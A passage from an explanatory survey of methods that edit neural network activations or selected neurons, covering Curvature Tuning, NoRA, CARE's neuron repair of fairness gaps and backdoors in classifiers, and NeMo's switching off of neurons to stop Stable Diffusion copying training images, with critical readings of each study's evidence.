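As β approaches 1, both terms approach ReLU, so one end of the range corresponds to the unedited network. The formula divides by zero at β = 1, so the code adds a millionth to the denominator. At β = 0, the first term becomes x/2, a straight line, and the second becomes ln(1 + e^x). An equal mix of the two bends gently, with a slope that rises from 1/4 for very negative inputs to 3/4 for very positive ones. Setting β = 0.5 and c = 1 gives Swish, the function inside the gated neurons of many language models.

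For example, take x = 1, β = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Then β/(1 − β) = 1 and 1/(1 − β) = 2. Before weighting, the Swish-like term is σ(1) = 0.73 and the SoftPlus term is 0.5·ln(1 + e²) = 1.06. The activation function outputs their average, 0.90, while ReLU outputs 1.

| Input x | ReLU (β = 1) | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
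| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

At β = 0.9, the function differs from ReLU by less than 0.003 once x is more than 0.5 away from zero. A mild edit therefore barely changes neurons that are firmly on or off and mainly affects those near their threshold. In the two-neuron network above, β = 0.9 lowers the peak at x = 1 from 1 to 0.93. If the classifier outputs "yes" only when f exceeds 0.95, its output for x = 1 changes from "yes" to "no", even though the weights are the same.

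### What the proof covers

The word "provable" in the paper's subtitle refers to a theorem about smoothness. According to the theorem, replacing every ReLU in a network with φ, using the same c between 0 and 1 and the same β below 1 and keeping the weights fixed, produces a smooth function with bounded gradients and curvature. The original network has zero curvature wherever curvature is defined, so for β strictly between 0 and 1 the edited network can bend where the original could not.

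Hu and colleagues prove that the new function belongs to a space of smooth functions, but only on a finite set of data points, where any smooth function has bounded derivatives. They call the edit a projection onto that space, though they don't prove that it finds the smooth function nearest to the original. The theorem also assumes layers that pair a linear operation with ReLU. Attention blocks don't have this structure, so in a transformer the guarantee holds only for individual MLP blocks. The theorem doesn't imply that the edit improves accuracy, which has to be tested by experiment.

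### One number, twelve datasets

The main experiments used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, convolutional classifiers named after their number of layers. All three had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hu and colleagues applied them to 12 other datasets, including Arabic characters, aircraft models and medical images.

The researchers' baseline was linear probing, which discards the classifier's last layer, freezes the rest, and trains a new linear classifier on the frozen layers' outputs. Curvature Tuning replaces the ReLUs and then does the same. The researchers chose β by comparing accuracy on a validation set of labelled images kept apart from the training data. They then measured accuracy on a separate test set and averaged it over three runs.

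The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. The number in brackets is how many values each method fits, excluding the linear classifier.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 73.96 (0) | 76.24 (0) | 76.52 (0) |
| One shared β | 75.34 (1) | 76.92 (1) | 76.55 (1) |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 73.64 (35,923) | 78.68 (79,443) | 80.42 (243,283) |
| Trained β and c | 78.26 (3,968) | 81.31 (45,440) | 81.34 (143,744) |

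A single β adds 1.38 percentage points of accuracy on the smallest network, 0.68 on the middle one and 0.03 on the largest. The largest gain is for ResNet-18 on Arabic characters, from 81.91% to 87.65%, while ResNet-152 gets slightly worse on the same dataset. Across all 36 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy rose in 25 and fell in ten. The search could always have chosen β = 1, which leaves the network unchanged, so in those ten cases choosing β on the validation set gave a worse result than making no change.

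The best β averaged 0.84 for ResNet-18, 0.94 for ResNet-50 and 0.96 for ResNet-152. Deeper networks tolerate less smoothing, possibly because they apply the function more times in succession, so even slight smoothing accumulates into a large change.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from curvature. In earlier experiments with ResNets, the team tried each half of the formula separately. The Swish-like half alone improved transfer accuracy by an average of 0.23% relative to the baseline, SoftPlus alone by 2.96%, and the combination by 3.46%. Both halves smooth the joint, but they shift the average activation in opposite directions. If only smoothing mattered, we would expect them to help about equally.

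### Resistance to attack

The paper's largest reported gains are against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image computed to make a classifier fail. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Hu and colleagues report that Curvature Tuning improved accuracy under this attack by a relative 1032.64% for ResNet-50 and 1494.46% for ResNet-152. The accuracies themselves, in per cent, look more modest.

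| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 → 14.93 | 4.47 → 6.90 | 0.00 → 7.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.10 → 12.08 | 4.43 → 7.90 | 0.30 → 9.30 |
| ResNet-152 | 11.47 → 15.00 | 5.40 → 7.70 | 0.30 → 13.53 |

For ResNet-152, the relative gains on the three datasets are 31%, 43% and 4,410%, and the headline figure is their mean. The 4,410% gain starts from a baseline of three correct images out of a thousand. For ResNet-18, the ImageNet baseline is zero, so the relative gain is undefined, and the mean over the other two datasets is 44%.

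Although accuracy rose from 0.3% to 13.5%, the edited network still fails on most attacked images. Under ℓ2 attacks, which limit the total size of the change to the image, the mean relative gains were between 0.39% and 3.62%. Under ordinary corruptions such as noise and fog, they were 0.30% or less.

The researchers may have chosen β for these tests using the same images they used for the reported scores. None of the 27 scores for attacks and corruptions fell below its baseline, as one would expect if they had, whereas ten of the 36 transfer results did. Because they had only one number to choose, any resulting bias is probably small compared with the ℓ∞ gains on ImageNet, but it could account for much of the gain under corruptions.

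### Is a search over β "training-free"?

The paper's title describes the one-number version as training-free. The method passes the test set out in the first section because gradient descent changes neither the weights nor β. However, it still requires labelled images from the new task. Each candidate β also changes the features that the linear classifier receives, so the user has to repeat linear probing, training a new classifier for every candidate.

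Whether this matters depends on the comparison. A search over one number takes little compute compared with fine-tuning and has little room to overfit. But it makes more use of the labels than linear probing does, for a gain of 0.03 points on ResNet-152. "Needs no backpropagation through the network" would describe the method more exactly than "training-free".

The label also fits poorly with the paper's best-known accuracy figures. The abstract reports that Curvature Tuning achieves gains of 8.59% and 8.34% over linear probing on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, but these come from the version that trains tens of thousands of coefficients. The version with a single β achieves gains of 1.16% and 0.02%.

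### From a search to gradient descent

Trial and error works for one coefficient, or for a few selected neurons, as in the repair method of the next section. Thousands of coefficients are usually set by gradient descent, an approach that predates Curvature Tuning. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced (IA)³, which freezes a language model's weights and learns one multiplier for each MLP neuron. It also learns multipliers for the keys and values, two sets of vectors that attention blocks use to pass information between tokens. Every multiplier starts at 1, so training begins from the unedited model. For the MLP neurons, this is the scaling edit of the first section, applied to all of them at once with learned coefficients. As with that edit, the final multipliers can be merged into the weight matrices.

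Trainable Curvature Tuning gives each neuron its own β and c. In a convolutional network that means one pair per feature map. ResNet-50 applies activation functions to 22,720 feature maps in all, hence the 45,440 coefficients in the table, which amount to about 0.2% of the network's parameters. (ResNet-18 has half as many coefficients as this rule would give, probably because the two activation functions in each of its blocks share a pair.)

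The natural comparison is LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a low-rank change, BA, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The thin matrices B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W₀.

Trainable Curvature Tuning beat rank-1 LoRA on average for all three ResNets while training fewer parameters, but there are reasons to discount this result. LoRA and its linear classifier used a learning rate of 0.0001, while Curvature Tuning used 0.001 for the classifier and 0.1 for the coefficients. On ResNet-18, LoRA did worse than plain linear probing, and on the flower dataset it scored 67.53% against linear probing's 80.86%. LoRA starts from the same frozen network and also trains a classifier, so this looks like a badly tuned baseline. Higher ranks might also have done better.

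The average also depends heavily on one dataset. On ResNet-152, trained coefficients beat LoRA by a mean relative margin of 1.70%, and nearly all of that comes from telling aircraft models apart (58.16% against 48.84%). LoRA did better on five of the 12 datasets. The evidence is stronger for ResNet-50, where trained coefficients beat LoRA on 11 of the 12.

Transformers gave the opposite result. Hu and colleagues replaced the usual smooth activation function with ReLU in two versions of Swin, an image transformer, and trained them on ten easy ImageNet classes, which left both models with weak features. They then moved the models to the 12 datasets.

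| Method | Swin-T | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 41.64 (0) | 40.52 (0) |
| One shared β | 42.16 (1) | 40.56 (1) |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 49.75 (74,832) | 50.48 (148,560) |
| Trained β and c | 45.11 (532) | 44.94 (868) |

The coefficient counts here are oddly low. Swin-T has 17,664 MLP neurons, so one pair per neuron would make 35,328 coefficients, but the actual count is 532. That fits one pair for each row of positions in each layer's feature maps (266 rows in all). If the code did this, all neurons in a layer shared the same coefficients, and the activation function varied across parts of the image. The experiment would then not show how well per-neuron coefficients work in a transformer.

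### Sharing coefficients within groups

Yin, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity*, tested trained activation functions in transformers more directly. Their method, NoRA, replaces each activation function with a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another:

φ(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a_m·x^m) / (1 + |b₀ + b₁x + … + b_n·x^n|)

Such functions can closely imitate common activation functions, so the edited network starts out behaving much like the original. The 1 and the absolute value in the denominator prevent division by zero, but a small change to a coefficient there can still change the output considerably. If the denominator is 1 + |0.1·x|, an input of 10 has its numerator divided by 2. Raising the coefficient to 0.2 increases the divisor to 3, so the output drops by a third. NoRA therefore restricts how the coefficients can change by learning a low-rank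 update to them, as LoRA does. The update starts at zero.

Yin and colleagues consider one function for all neurons too limited and one per neuron too resource-intensive, so they divide the neurons of each layer into groups that share a function. They compared NoRA with full fine-tuning and several methods that use fewer resources on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. All the methods also trained the final classification layer.

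| Method | Trained parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 5.54 million | 90.71% | 77.19% |
| LoRA | 0.33 million | 91.05% | 77.68% |
| NoRA | 0.02 million | 90.88% | 77.46% |
| NoRA with LoRA | 0.35 million | 91.24% | 77.76% |

NoRA's efficiency is striking, but the accuracy ranking means little. Its lead over full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 is 17 images in a test set of 10,000. In a second experiment, which varied the number of groups and used a slightly higher rank, NoRA reached about 92.2% with eight groups per layer. That is more than one percentage point above its score in the table and higher than every other method's score there. Changing NoRA's settings thus affected accuracy more than switching from NoRA to full fine-tuning or LoRA.

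The second experiment is more informative about neurons. As the number of groups rose from 8 to 64, accuracy rose from about 92.2% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from about 77.6% to 79.6% on CIFAR-100, while the number of trained coefficients rose only from about 13,000 to 28,000. ViT-Tiny has 768 neurons in each MLP block, so each group shrank from 96 neurons to 12. Letting neurons differ from one another seems to improve accuracy, but smaller groups also add coefficients, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

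There is less evidence for language models. Yin and colleagues tested NoRA on LLaMA3-8B only in combination with LoRA. After training on instruction datasets, the combination scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than LoRA alone on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects. Scores in a few subject areas got slightly worse. This suggests that training a language model's activation functions can slightly improve on weight changes alone, but it doesn't show that it can replace them.

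### Where adjustment becomes fine-tuning

Neither the mathematical form of an edit nor the number of trained values separates adjustment from fine-tuning. The scheme of Xu and colleagues covers both. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze a language model and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. On mathematical reasoning, this matched the accuracy of models in which the same kind of training could change every weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the vectors contained roughly 130,000 numbers, about 0.0016% of the parameter count. That is fewer than the 143,744 coefficients that Curvature Tuning trained in ResNet-152.

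A better sign is whether the edit can fit, and overfit, a new task. With one β, ResNet-152 scored 89.82% on a dataset of tissue images, almost the same as with linear probing (89.91%). It dropped to 83.60% with trained coefficients and 84.94% with LoRA. On a dataset of textures, trained coefficients lowered its accuracy by another 3.6 points. The same freedom that raised accuracy on aircraft from 38.74% to 58.16% made these losses possible. Trained coefficients therefore need the same precautions as fine-tuning: a suitable learning rate, a validation set, and a check for what got worse.

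One multiplier can push the residual stream in only one direction. But the block from the first section has 14,000 output vectors, which will normally span all 4,000 dimensions of the stream, so for any single input some set of multipliers could produce almost any output. The multipliers cannot choose that output separately for every input, because each neuron still responds to the inputs it learned to respond to in training. The 14,000 multipliers are also only slightly fewer than the 18,000 numbers that rank-1 LoRA would use on the same output matrix.

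Trained coefficients are also harder to interpret than a single fixed value such as β = 0.9, whose effect on a ReLU is easy to work out. When Hu and colleagues plotted the trained coefficients, most datasets gave a sharp U shape, with many values of β close to 0 or 1. Training had barely changed some neurons' activation functions and had given others a much gentler bend, or made them nearly linear where c was also close to 1. The plots don't show what any of those neurons responded to, or why it needed a different function.

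## Repairing a classifier by rescaling its faulty neurons

Curvature Tuning adapts a classifier to a new task by changing every neuron. When a classifier has one known fault, such as favouring men over women, one can instead look for the neurons that cause the fault and adjust only those. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun et al., 2022) presented CARE, a method that does this.

CARE adjusts the weights of the chosen neurons rather than scaling their activations directly. In a ReLU network, the two edits can have the same effect, because multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. Changing the weights separately can also alter which inputs the neuron responds to, but it requires choosing one number per weight instead of one per neuron.

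### From a fault to a list of neurons

The user first states the desired property as something measurable. Sun and colleagues worked with three kinds:

- **Fairness.** The probability of a favourable prediction may differ between groups, such as women and men, by no more than a set limit.
- **No backdoor.** A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Whenever an image contains a certain mark, called the trigger, the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class. The share of marked images for which this happens must stay below a limit.
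- **Safety.** The share of inputs for which the output breaks a stated rule must stay below a limit.

If the network violates the property, the next step is to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributes. CARE holds the neuron's activation at a fixed value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages a measure y of the misbehaviour:

E[y | do(h = β)]

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation h to β. For a backdoor, y is the network's score for the attacker's class. For fairness, y is the difference in score between two records that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. Like ablation, this method intervenes on the network instead of estimating the effect from gradients. It takes longer than a gradient estimate, but the time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. It took two minutes for a 139-neuron network that predicts whether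 a person earns over $50,000.

CARE then ranks the neurons and keeps the top 10%, which in the income network came to 13.

### Searching with a swarm

To find new weights for these neurons, Sun and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. It keeps 20 candidate repairs, called particles, each of which is a complete list of values for the weights being adjusted. In every round, the program tests all 20 particles and then moves each one. Each move combines 0.8 times the particle's previous move, a pull towards the best values that particle has reached, and a pull towards the best values any particle has reached. The strength of each pull is a random number between 0 and 0.41.

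Suppose one weight is 1.0 in some particle and its last move was 0.1. The particle's own best value is 1.2, the swarm's best is 1.5, and the random strengths are 0.2 and 0.3. The next move is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.27, so the weight becomes 1.27. (According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with no velocity. Taken literally, no particle would ever move, since all the pulls would be zero, so the code presumably scatters them a little.)

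The best candidate is the one with the lowest value of

(1 − α)·U + α·(1 − accuracy)

where U is the rate of misbehaviour and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters. With α = 0.8, losing one percentage point of accuracy costs as much as four points of misbehaviour. A candidate with 2% misbehaviour and 86% accuracy then scores 0.116 and beats one with no misbehaviour and 80% accuracy, which scores 0.16. Both quantities are counts of right and wrong outputs, which change in jumps and give gradient descent no slope to follow. A swarm needs only the score.

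The search stops when the network satisfies the property, after ten rounds without improvement, or after 100 rounds in total. CARE then rejects the repair if accuracy has fallen by more than three points. For the income network, the search stopped after 17 rounds, with the gap between women and men down from 1.3% to 0.7% and accuracy down from 88% to 86%.

### What CARE repaired

For fairness, Sun and colleagues set a limit of 1% and repaired three networks of about 140 neurons each.

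| Network | Attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 88% → 85% |
| Income | Age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 88% → 86% |
| Income | Gender | 1.30% | 0.70% | 88% → 86% |
| Credit | Age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit | Gender | 5.24% | 3.74% | 100% → 100% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 92% → 91% |

The gap shrank by 61.9% on average. The paper counts all six as successful repairs, but three still exceed the limit. The credit network's 100% accuracy is also suspicious. A perfect score on new borrowers is implausible, so accuracy was probably measured on the network's training records and may not reveal damage to its predictions for other people.

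The backdoor results look stronger. The networks classified traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing, and the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. CARE cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to under 1%. Accuracy barely changed for traffic signs (96.57% to 96.54%), fell by 0.4 points for digits, and rose from 91.36% to 91.99% for clothing.

However, Sun and colleagues used the test images both in the search and to calculate the reported success rate. They also assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed one from the network's behaviour and used the reconstruction in the reported tests. They acknowledge that such reconstructions don't look quite like the original. The results therefore show that the network stopped responding to the reconstructed trigger on images used in the repair, but don't directly show that the attacker's white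 square stopped working.

To reduce safety violations, the team repaired three networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. On 10,000 inputs for which each original network broke a safety rule, the repaired networks broke it in 0.65%, 0% and 0.01% of cases. On another 10,000 inputs that the originals had handled correctly, the repaired networks never broke the rule. A low violation rate on sampled inputs is weaker evidence of safety than a proof, which some repair methods based on constraint solving can provide for the inputs they cover.

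### Chosen neurons against random ones

Sun and colleagues repeated the search with neurons picked at random, with neurons picked by gradient, and with all the network's weights. The table shows the average reduction in each fault and, in brackets, the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Neurons adjusted | Backdoors | Unfairness | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 99.5% (−0.1) | 61.9% (1.5) | 99.8% (0.0) |
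| Chosen by gradient | 27.4% (0.2) | 73.6% (17.8) | 35.7% (0.0) |
| Random | 6.4% (2.3) | 73.7% (11.8) | 24.4% (0.0) |
| All | 36.2% (0.4) | 67.8% (20.1) | 74.2% (0.0) |

The success of the backdoor repairs depended almost entirely on which neurons were rescaled. Rescaling random neurons narrowed the fairness gap more than rescaling the ones CARE chose, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so almost any damage to it can narrow the gap. Fairness repairs are therefore hard to judge without accuracy figures.

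The comparison somewhat favours CARE. Sun and colleagues chose α for each repair, from 0.1 to 0.8, after seeing how CARE performed at different values, then used the same α for the alternatives. A higher α might have saved some of the accuracy the random repairs lost. The search over all weights also had a time limit and hadn't converged.

### Larger networks and later methods

Researchers still use this approach. NeuRecoverLite, described in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), looks for weights that affected the failures but not the correct predictions. It then runs a particle swarm search whose objective rewards both fixing failures and preserving correct predictions.

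CARE did less well on larger networks. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, SHARPEN, and with IR, which locates influential neurons and then trains them by gradient descent. They planted three kinds of backdoor in each of three image classifiers, used 1,000 images from the test set for repair, and measured the backdoor's success on the remaining test images. The table shows the average percentage changes over the three backdoors.

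| Network | Measure | CARE | IR | SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Backdoor success | −97.9 | −97.9 | −98.7 |
| | Accuracy | −5.8 | −16.6 | −1.0 |
| ResNet18 | Backdoor success | −94.4 | −98.7 | −100.0 |
| | Accuracy | −4.3 | −9.6 | +4.7 |
| VGG16 | Backdoor success | −0.8 | −91.0 | −91.9 |
| | Accuracy | −2.2 | −43.7 | −5.3 |

On VGG16, which received larger images than the other two networks, CARE ran for about 11 hours and left the backdoors almost intact, while SHARPEN took three minutes.

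SHARPEN also selects a few neurons and searches for new weights without gradients, but it does both differently. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output in the attacked network and in a clean copy from before the attack, then picks the neurons whose contributions differ most. Its search method, CMA-ES, samples random candidates and uses the good ones to estimate which weights should change together. The same search reduced a VGG13 backdoor by 99.1% with the selected neurons but only 0.5% with randomly chosen ones. In the income network, changing random neurons still reduced unfairness by 36%. As in CARE's control, a backdoor seems to depend on particular neurons, while many different changes can reduce unfairness.

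Needing a clean copy of the model is a serious limitation. A company that downloads a poisoned model usually has no clean version, and one that did could use it instead. Some of the published figures also can't be right. One rival method reportedly raised ResNet18's accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would put it above 100%.

IR provides the closest comparison with training on the same small dataset. It removed the backdoors about as thoroughly as SHARPEN but lost far more accuracy, which suggests that training a few neurons by gradient descent on 1,000 images can do a lot of damage. Sun, Chen and colleagues didn't test ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network on those images, so their results don't show that a search beats fine-tuning in general.

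For ordinary classification errors, the evidence favours changing the whole model. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods, including CARE, on five image datasets. It used separate images for repair, for choosing the best repaired version, and for the final test.

| Average result | Whole-model methods | Neuron-level methods |
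|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 14.82% | 7.32% |
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −1.01% |
| New errors, as a share of test images | 1.94% | 1.72% |

The whole-model methods mostly retrain or fine-tune the network on extra or carefully selected data. A method corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 trials, and ten of those trials used whole-model methods. Neuron-level search caused fewer new errors than neuron-level training. Arachne, a search method, caused new errors on 0.48% of test images on average, compared with 4.05% for IR. But methods that caused fewer new errors also tended to correct fewer existing ones.

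The search was not always faster, either. On ImageNet, CARE took 65 hours, while one retraining method took 12 and one fine-tuning method took just under 26. The methods did not all receive the same data, so the study compares them as people would use them and doesn't isolate the effect of searching instead of training. It also left out backdoors, where selecting neurons seems to help most.

### Thresholds in a brain tumour classifier

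Mammadova (2025) tried a simpler edit that doesn't involve looking for faulty neurons. For her master's thesis at ADA University in Azerbaijan, *Refining Neural Network Interpretability through Activation Modification Techniques*, she trained one small fully connected network to sort 3,264 brain scans into three tumour types and "no tumour". The network had six hidden layers and about 1,000 hidden neurons. Her edit multiplies activations by one coefficient if they exceed 10% of the largest activation in their layer and by another if they don't. The threshold depends on the image, so the same neuron may count as strong on one scan and weak on another.

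Mammadova chose the 10% threshold by looking at activation heatmaps, then tried 100 pairs of coefficients on images the network had misclassified. The best pair left strong activations unchanged and multiplied weak ones by 0.44. This cuts the weak activations by more than half, although the thesis describes it as boosting weak neurons.

The headline gain of 14 points comes from a network that had barely been trained. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

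| Training | Gain in points | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 14.37 | 59.99% | 74.36% |
| 20 epochs | 4.58 | 73.57% | 78.15% |
| 40 epochs (main network) | 3 | 79% | 82% |

Ten more epochs of ordinary training raised the first network's accuracy by 13.58 points, nearly as much as the edit did. The edit added less accuracy to better networks. The main network's gain of three points means it classified roughly ten more images correctly in a test set of about 326.

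It is unclear whether these gains were measured on held-out images. According to the methods chapter, Mammadova tuned the coefficients on misclassified training images and then applied them to the test set. But according to the results chapter, she collected misclassified test images and adjusted activations on those. If the results chapter is right, she chose the coefficients partly on the same images she used to report the gain.

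The edit reportedly corrected 90% of the misclassified images, yet accuracy rose by only three points. This is troubling whether those images came from the test set or the training set. If they came from the test set, where the main network was wrong 21% of the time, the corrections should have raised accuracy by about 19 points. The edit must therefore have introduced errors on about 16% of the test images, or one in five of those the network had classified correctly. If they came from the training set, the 90% success rate did not carry over to new images.

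A later experiment in the thesis also casts doubt on the gain. Mammadova tested four ways of setting the threshold between strong and weak activations, with 24 pairs of coefficients, on 100 test images. The unedited network got 87% right, and no combination did better. The pair closest to her earlier choice (1 for strong activations and 0.5 for weak ones) scored 82% with what appears to be the original threshold rule. One of the four methods was meant as a random control, but its scores depend only on the coefficient for weak activations, so it seems to have put every neuron in the weak group instead of a random selection.

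### How a search overfits

Freezing the weights does not prevent overfitting, because a search can settle on a lucky winner just as gradient descent can.

Suppose a network classifies 80% of all images correctly and none of 100 possible edits improves that accuracy. On a repair set of 100 images, each edited network's measured accuracy will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of four points. If these chance errors were independent, the best of the 100 would typically score about 90%, and its apparent gain of ten points would vanish on new images. In practice, edited versions of one network agree on most images, so the effect is smaller, but the best-scoring network still looks better than it is.

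Overfitting gets worse when the search has more freedom. Curvature Tuning searches over a single β, but CARE's swarm can score up to 2,000 candidates, each with its own values for every weight of the chosen neurons. Some of those candidates may fit peculiarities of the repair images and, when the repair targets a backdoor, of the reconstructed trigger as well.

A repair set that contains only errors, like Mammadova's, creates a further bias. The unedited network scores 0% on it, so even a harmful edit cannot lower the score. Mammadova found that the correct class was often ranked second, which means many arbitrary disturbances would "correct" an image by swapping the top two classes. CARE's accuracy term guards against this by penalising edits that make correct answers wrong, but only on the images it is given.

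You et al. criticise earlier repair studies for using test images in the repair, and avoid this by using three separate sets of images. The prompts used to repair a language model should likewise be separate from those used to test it, as the later section on repetition loops in Gemma 4 shows. A backdoor repair also needs a test with the attacker's real trigger, which researchers have if they planted the backdoor themselves.

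## Switching off neurons to stop a model copying its training images

Given certain prompts, some text-to-image models reproduce a picture from their training data almost exactly, whatever random noise they start from. Researchers call this memorisation, and it matters because the picture may be private or under copyright. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, claimed that a few neurons, often just one, are responsible for each copied picture, and that switching them off stops the copying. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, replied that this only hides the pictures and doesn't remove them from the model. All five members of the first team also worked on the second study.

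### Where the prompt enters the model

In training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and, over a few dozen steps, repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model whose noise predictor is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. A separate text encoder, CLIP, turns the prompt into an embedding with one vector for each token. The embedding enters the U-Net through 16 cross-attention layers, with six in the shrinking half, one in the middle and nine in the enlarging half. Each of these layers computes a key and a value from every token's vector. At each position in the picture, the layer uses the keys to set a weight for each token, then adds up the values in proportion to those weights.

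A "neuron" in NeMo is one coordinate of these value vectors. Unlike the MLP neurons of the first section, it has no activation function, so its activation is a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector. A developer can still store the edit in the model file. But the argument that training should align useful quantities with single coordinates doesn't apply, because one could mix the value coordinates within an attention head, undo the mixing in the next matrix, and get exactly the same images. This makes it rather surprising that single coordinates turned out to matter.

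### How NeMo narrows the search

Hintersdorf and colleagues started with 500 prompts known to cause copying. For 112 prompts, the model reproduces the whole training image (verbatim memorisation). For the rest, it repeats only a part or a layout, such as the same phone case with varying patterns (template memorisation).

NeMo detects memorisation from the first denoising step alone. For ordinary prompts, this step depends heavily on the starting noise, but for memorised prompts it leads towards the same picture from almost any start. NeMo therefore runs one step from ten random starts, subtracts the starting noise from each prediction, and compares the results in pairs using SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity. It classes the prompt as memorised if the highest score exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

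The next step looks for neurons with unusual activations. For each neuron, NeMo computes

z = (a − μ)/σ

where a is the neuron's average absolute activation over the tokens of the memorised prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantity over ordinary prompts. If μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, an activation of 1.1 gives z = 6. NeMo zeroes every neuron whose z is more than 5 away from zero and measures the similarity again. If the score is still too high, it lowers the threshold by 0.25 and repeats. Each further round also adds the most active neurons in each layer, because a neuron that varies a lot on ordinary prompts may never reach a high z.

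This selects too many neurons, with a median of 26.5 for verbatim prompts. NeMo then switches the candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and drops from the list any that don't make the model copy again. This leaves a median of four neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. The whole process takes about 15 seconds for a verbatim prompt and requires no gradients.

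If NeMo lists only one neuron as responsible, this shows that switching off that neuron is enough to stop the copying, but not that the neuron stores the picture. The list can depend on the order in which NeMo tests neurons in the last step. Suppose copying requires both neuron A and neuron B, and both are switched off. If NeMo switches A back on first, the copying doesn't resume because B is still off, so NeMo drops A and lists only B. Testing B first would have left only A.

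### What the edit achieved

The table shows median results for the verbatim prompts. SSCD, a network designed to detect copied pictures, scores each image's similarity to the training image, and a score above 0.7 counts as a copy. CLIP scores how well the image matches the prompt.

| Treatment | Similarity to training image | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 0.32 |
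| NeMo's neurons off | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Attention rescaled | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Prompt embedding adjusted | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Ten random tokens added | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The random neurons came from the same layers as NeMo's and were equal in number, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. The last three methods in the table, proposed by other researchers, prevent copying at least as well as NeMo does. However, they act while the model runs, so anyone with their own copy of the model can leave them out.

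For 28 of the verbatim prompts, NeMo narrowed the search to a single neuron. Two neurons in the first value layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Weakening the neurons worked less well than zeroing them. Halving their activations left the similarity at 0.62, and cutting them to a quarter left it at 0.20. Inverting the activations was barely better than zeroing them.

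The side effects looked small. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 of the neurons NeMo had selected most often and generated images from ordinary captions. The Fréchet Inception Distance, the measure of realism used in GAN Dissection, hardly changed.

The evidence for template prompts is weaker. Images generated from them scored only 0.04 for similarity to the training image before the edit, because the score compares whole pictures and misses partial copies. The team instead measured how much the edit changed the model's output. A change in output shows that the edit had an effect, but not that it removed the copied part. In a few cases, mostly template prompts, the copying continued even after NeMo switched off more than 100 neurons.

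The evaluation used new random starts but the same prompts that NeMo had used to choose the neurons. This is the weakest kind of held-out test described in the first section. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the selected neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. This claim is more modest than the one in their abstract.

### Reaching the same picture another way

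Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether other inputs could still produce the pictures. Because the U-Net receives a prompt only as an embedding, they searched over embeddings instead of wordings. They left the edited model's weights unchanged and used gradient descent to adjust the embedding's 59,136 numbers for a fixed number of steps, usually 50, so that the model would rebuild the training image from noise. Then they generated images from the final embedding and checked whether these were copies.

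They tested NeMo and a second method, which deletes the 1% of weights in certain MLP layers that seem most important for memorised prompts. The second method is adapted from Wanda, a technique for pruning language models. They counted an image as copied if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7.

| Model and images | Copied with original prompt | Copied after 50 search steps |
|---|---|---|
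| Unedited, memorised images | 98% | n/a |
| NeMo, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda, memorised images | 0% | 72% |
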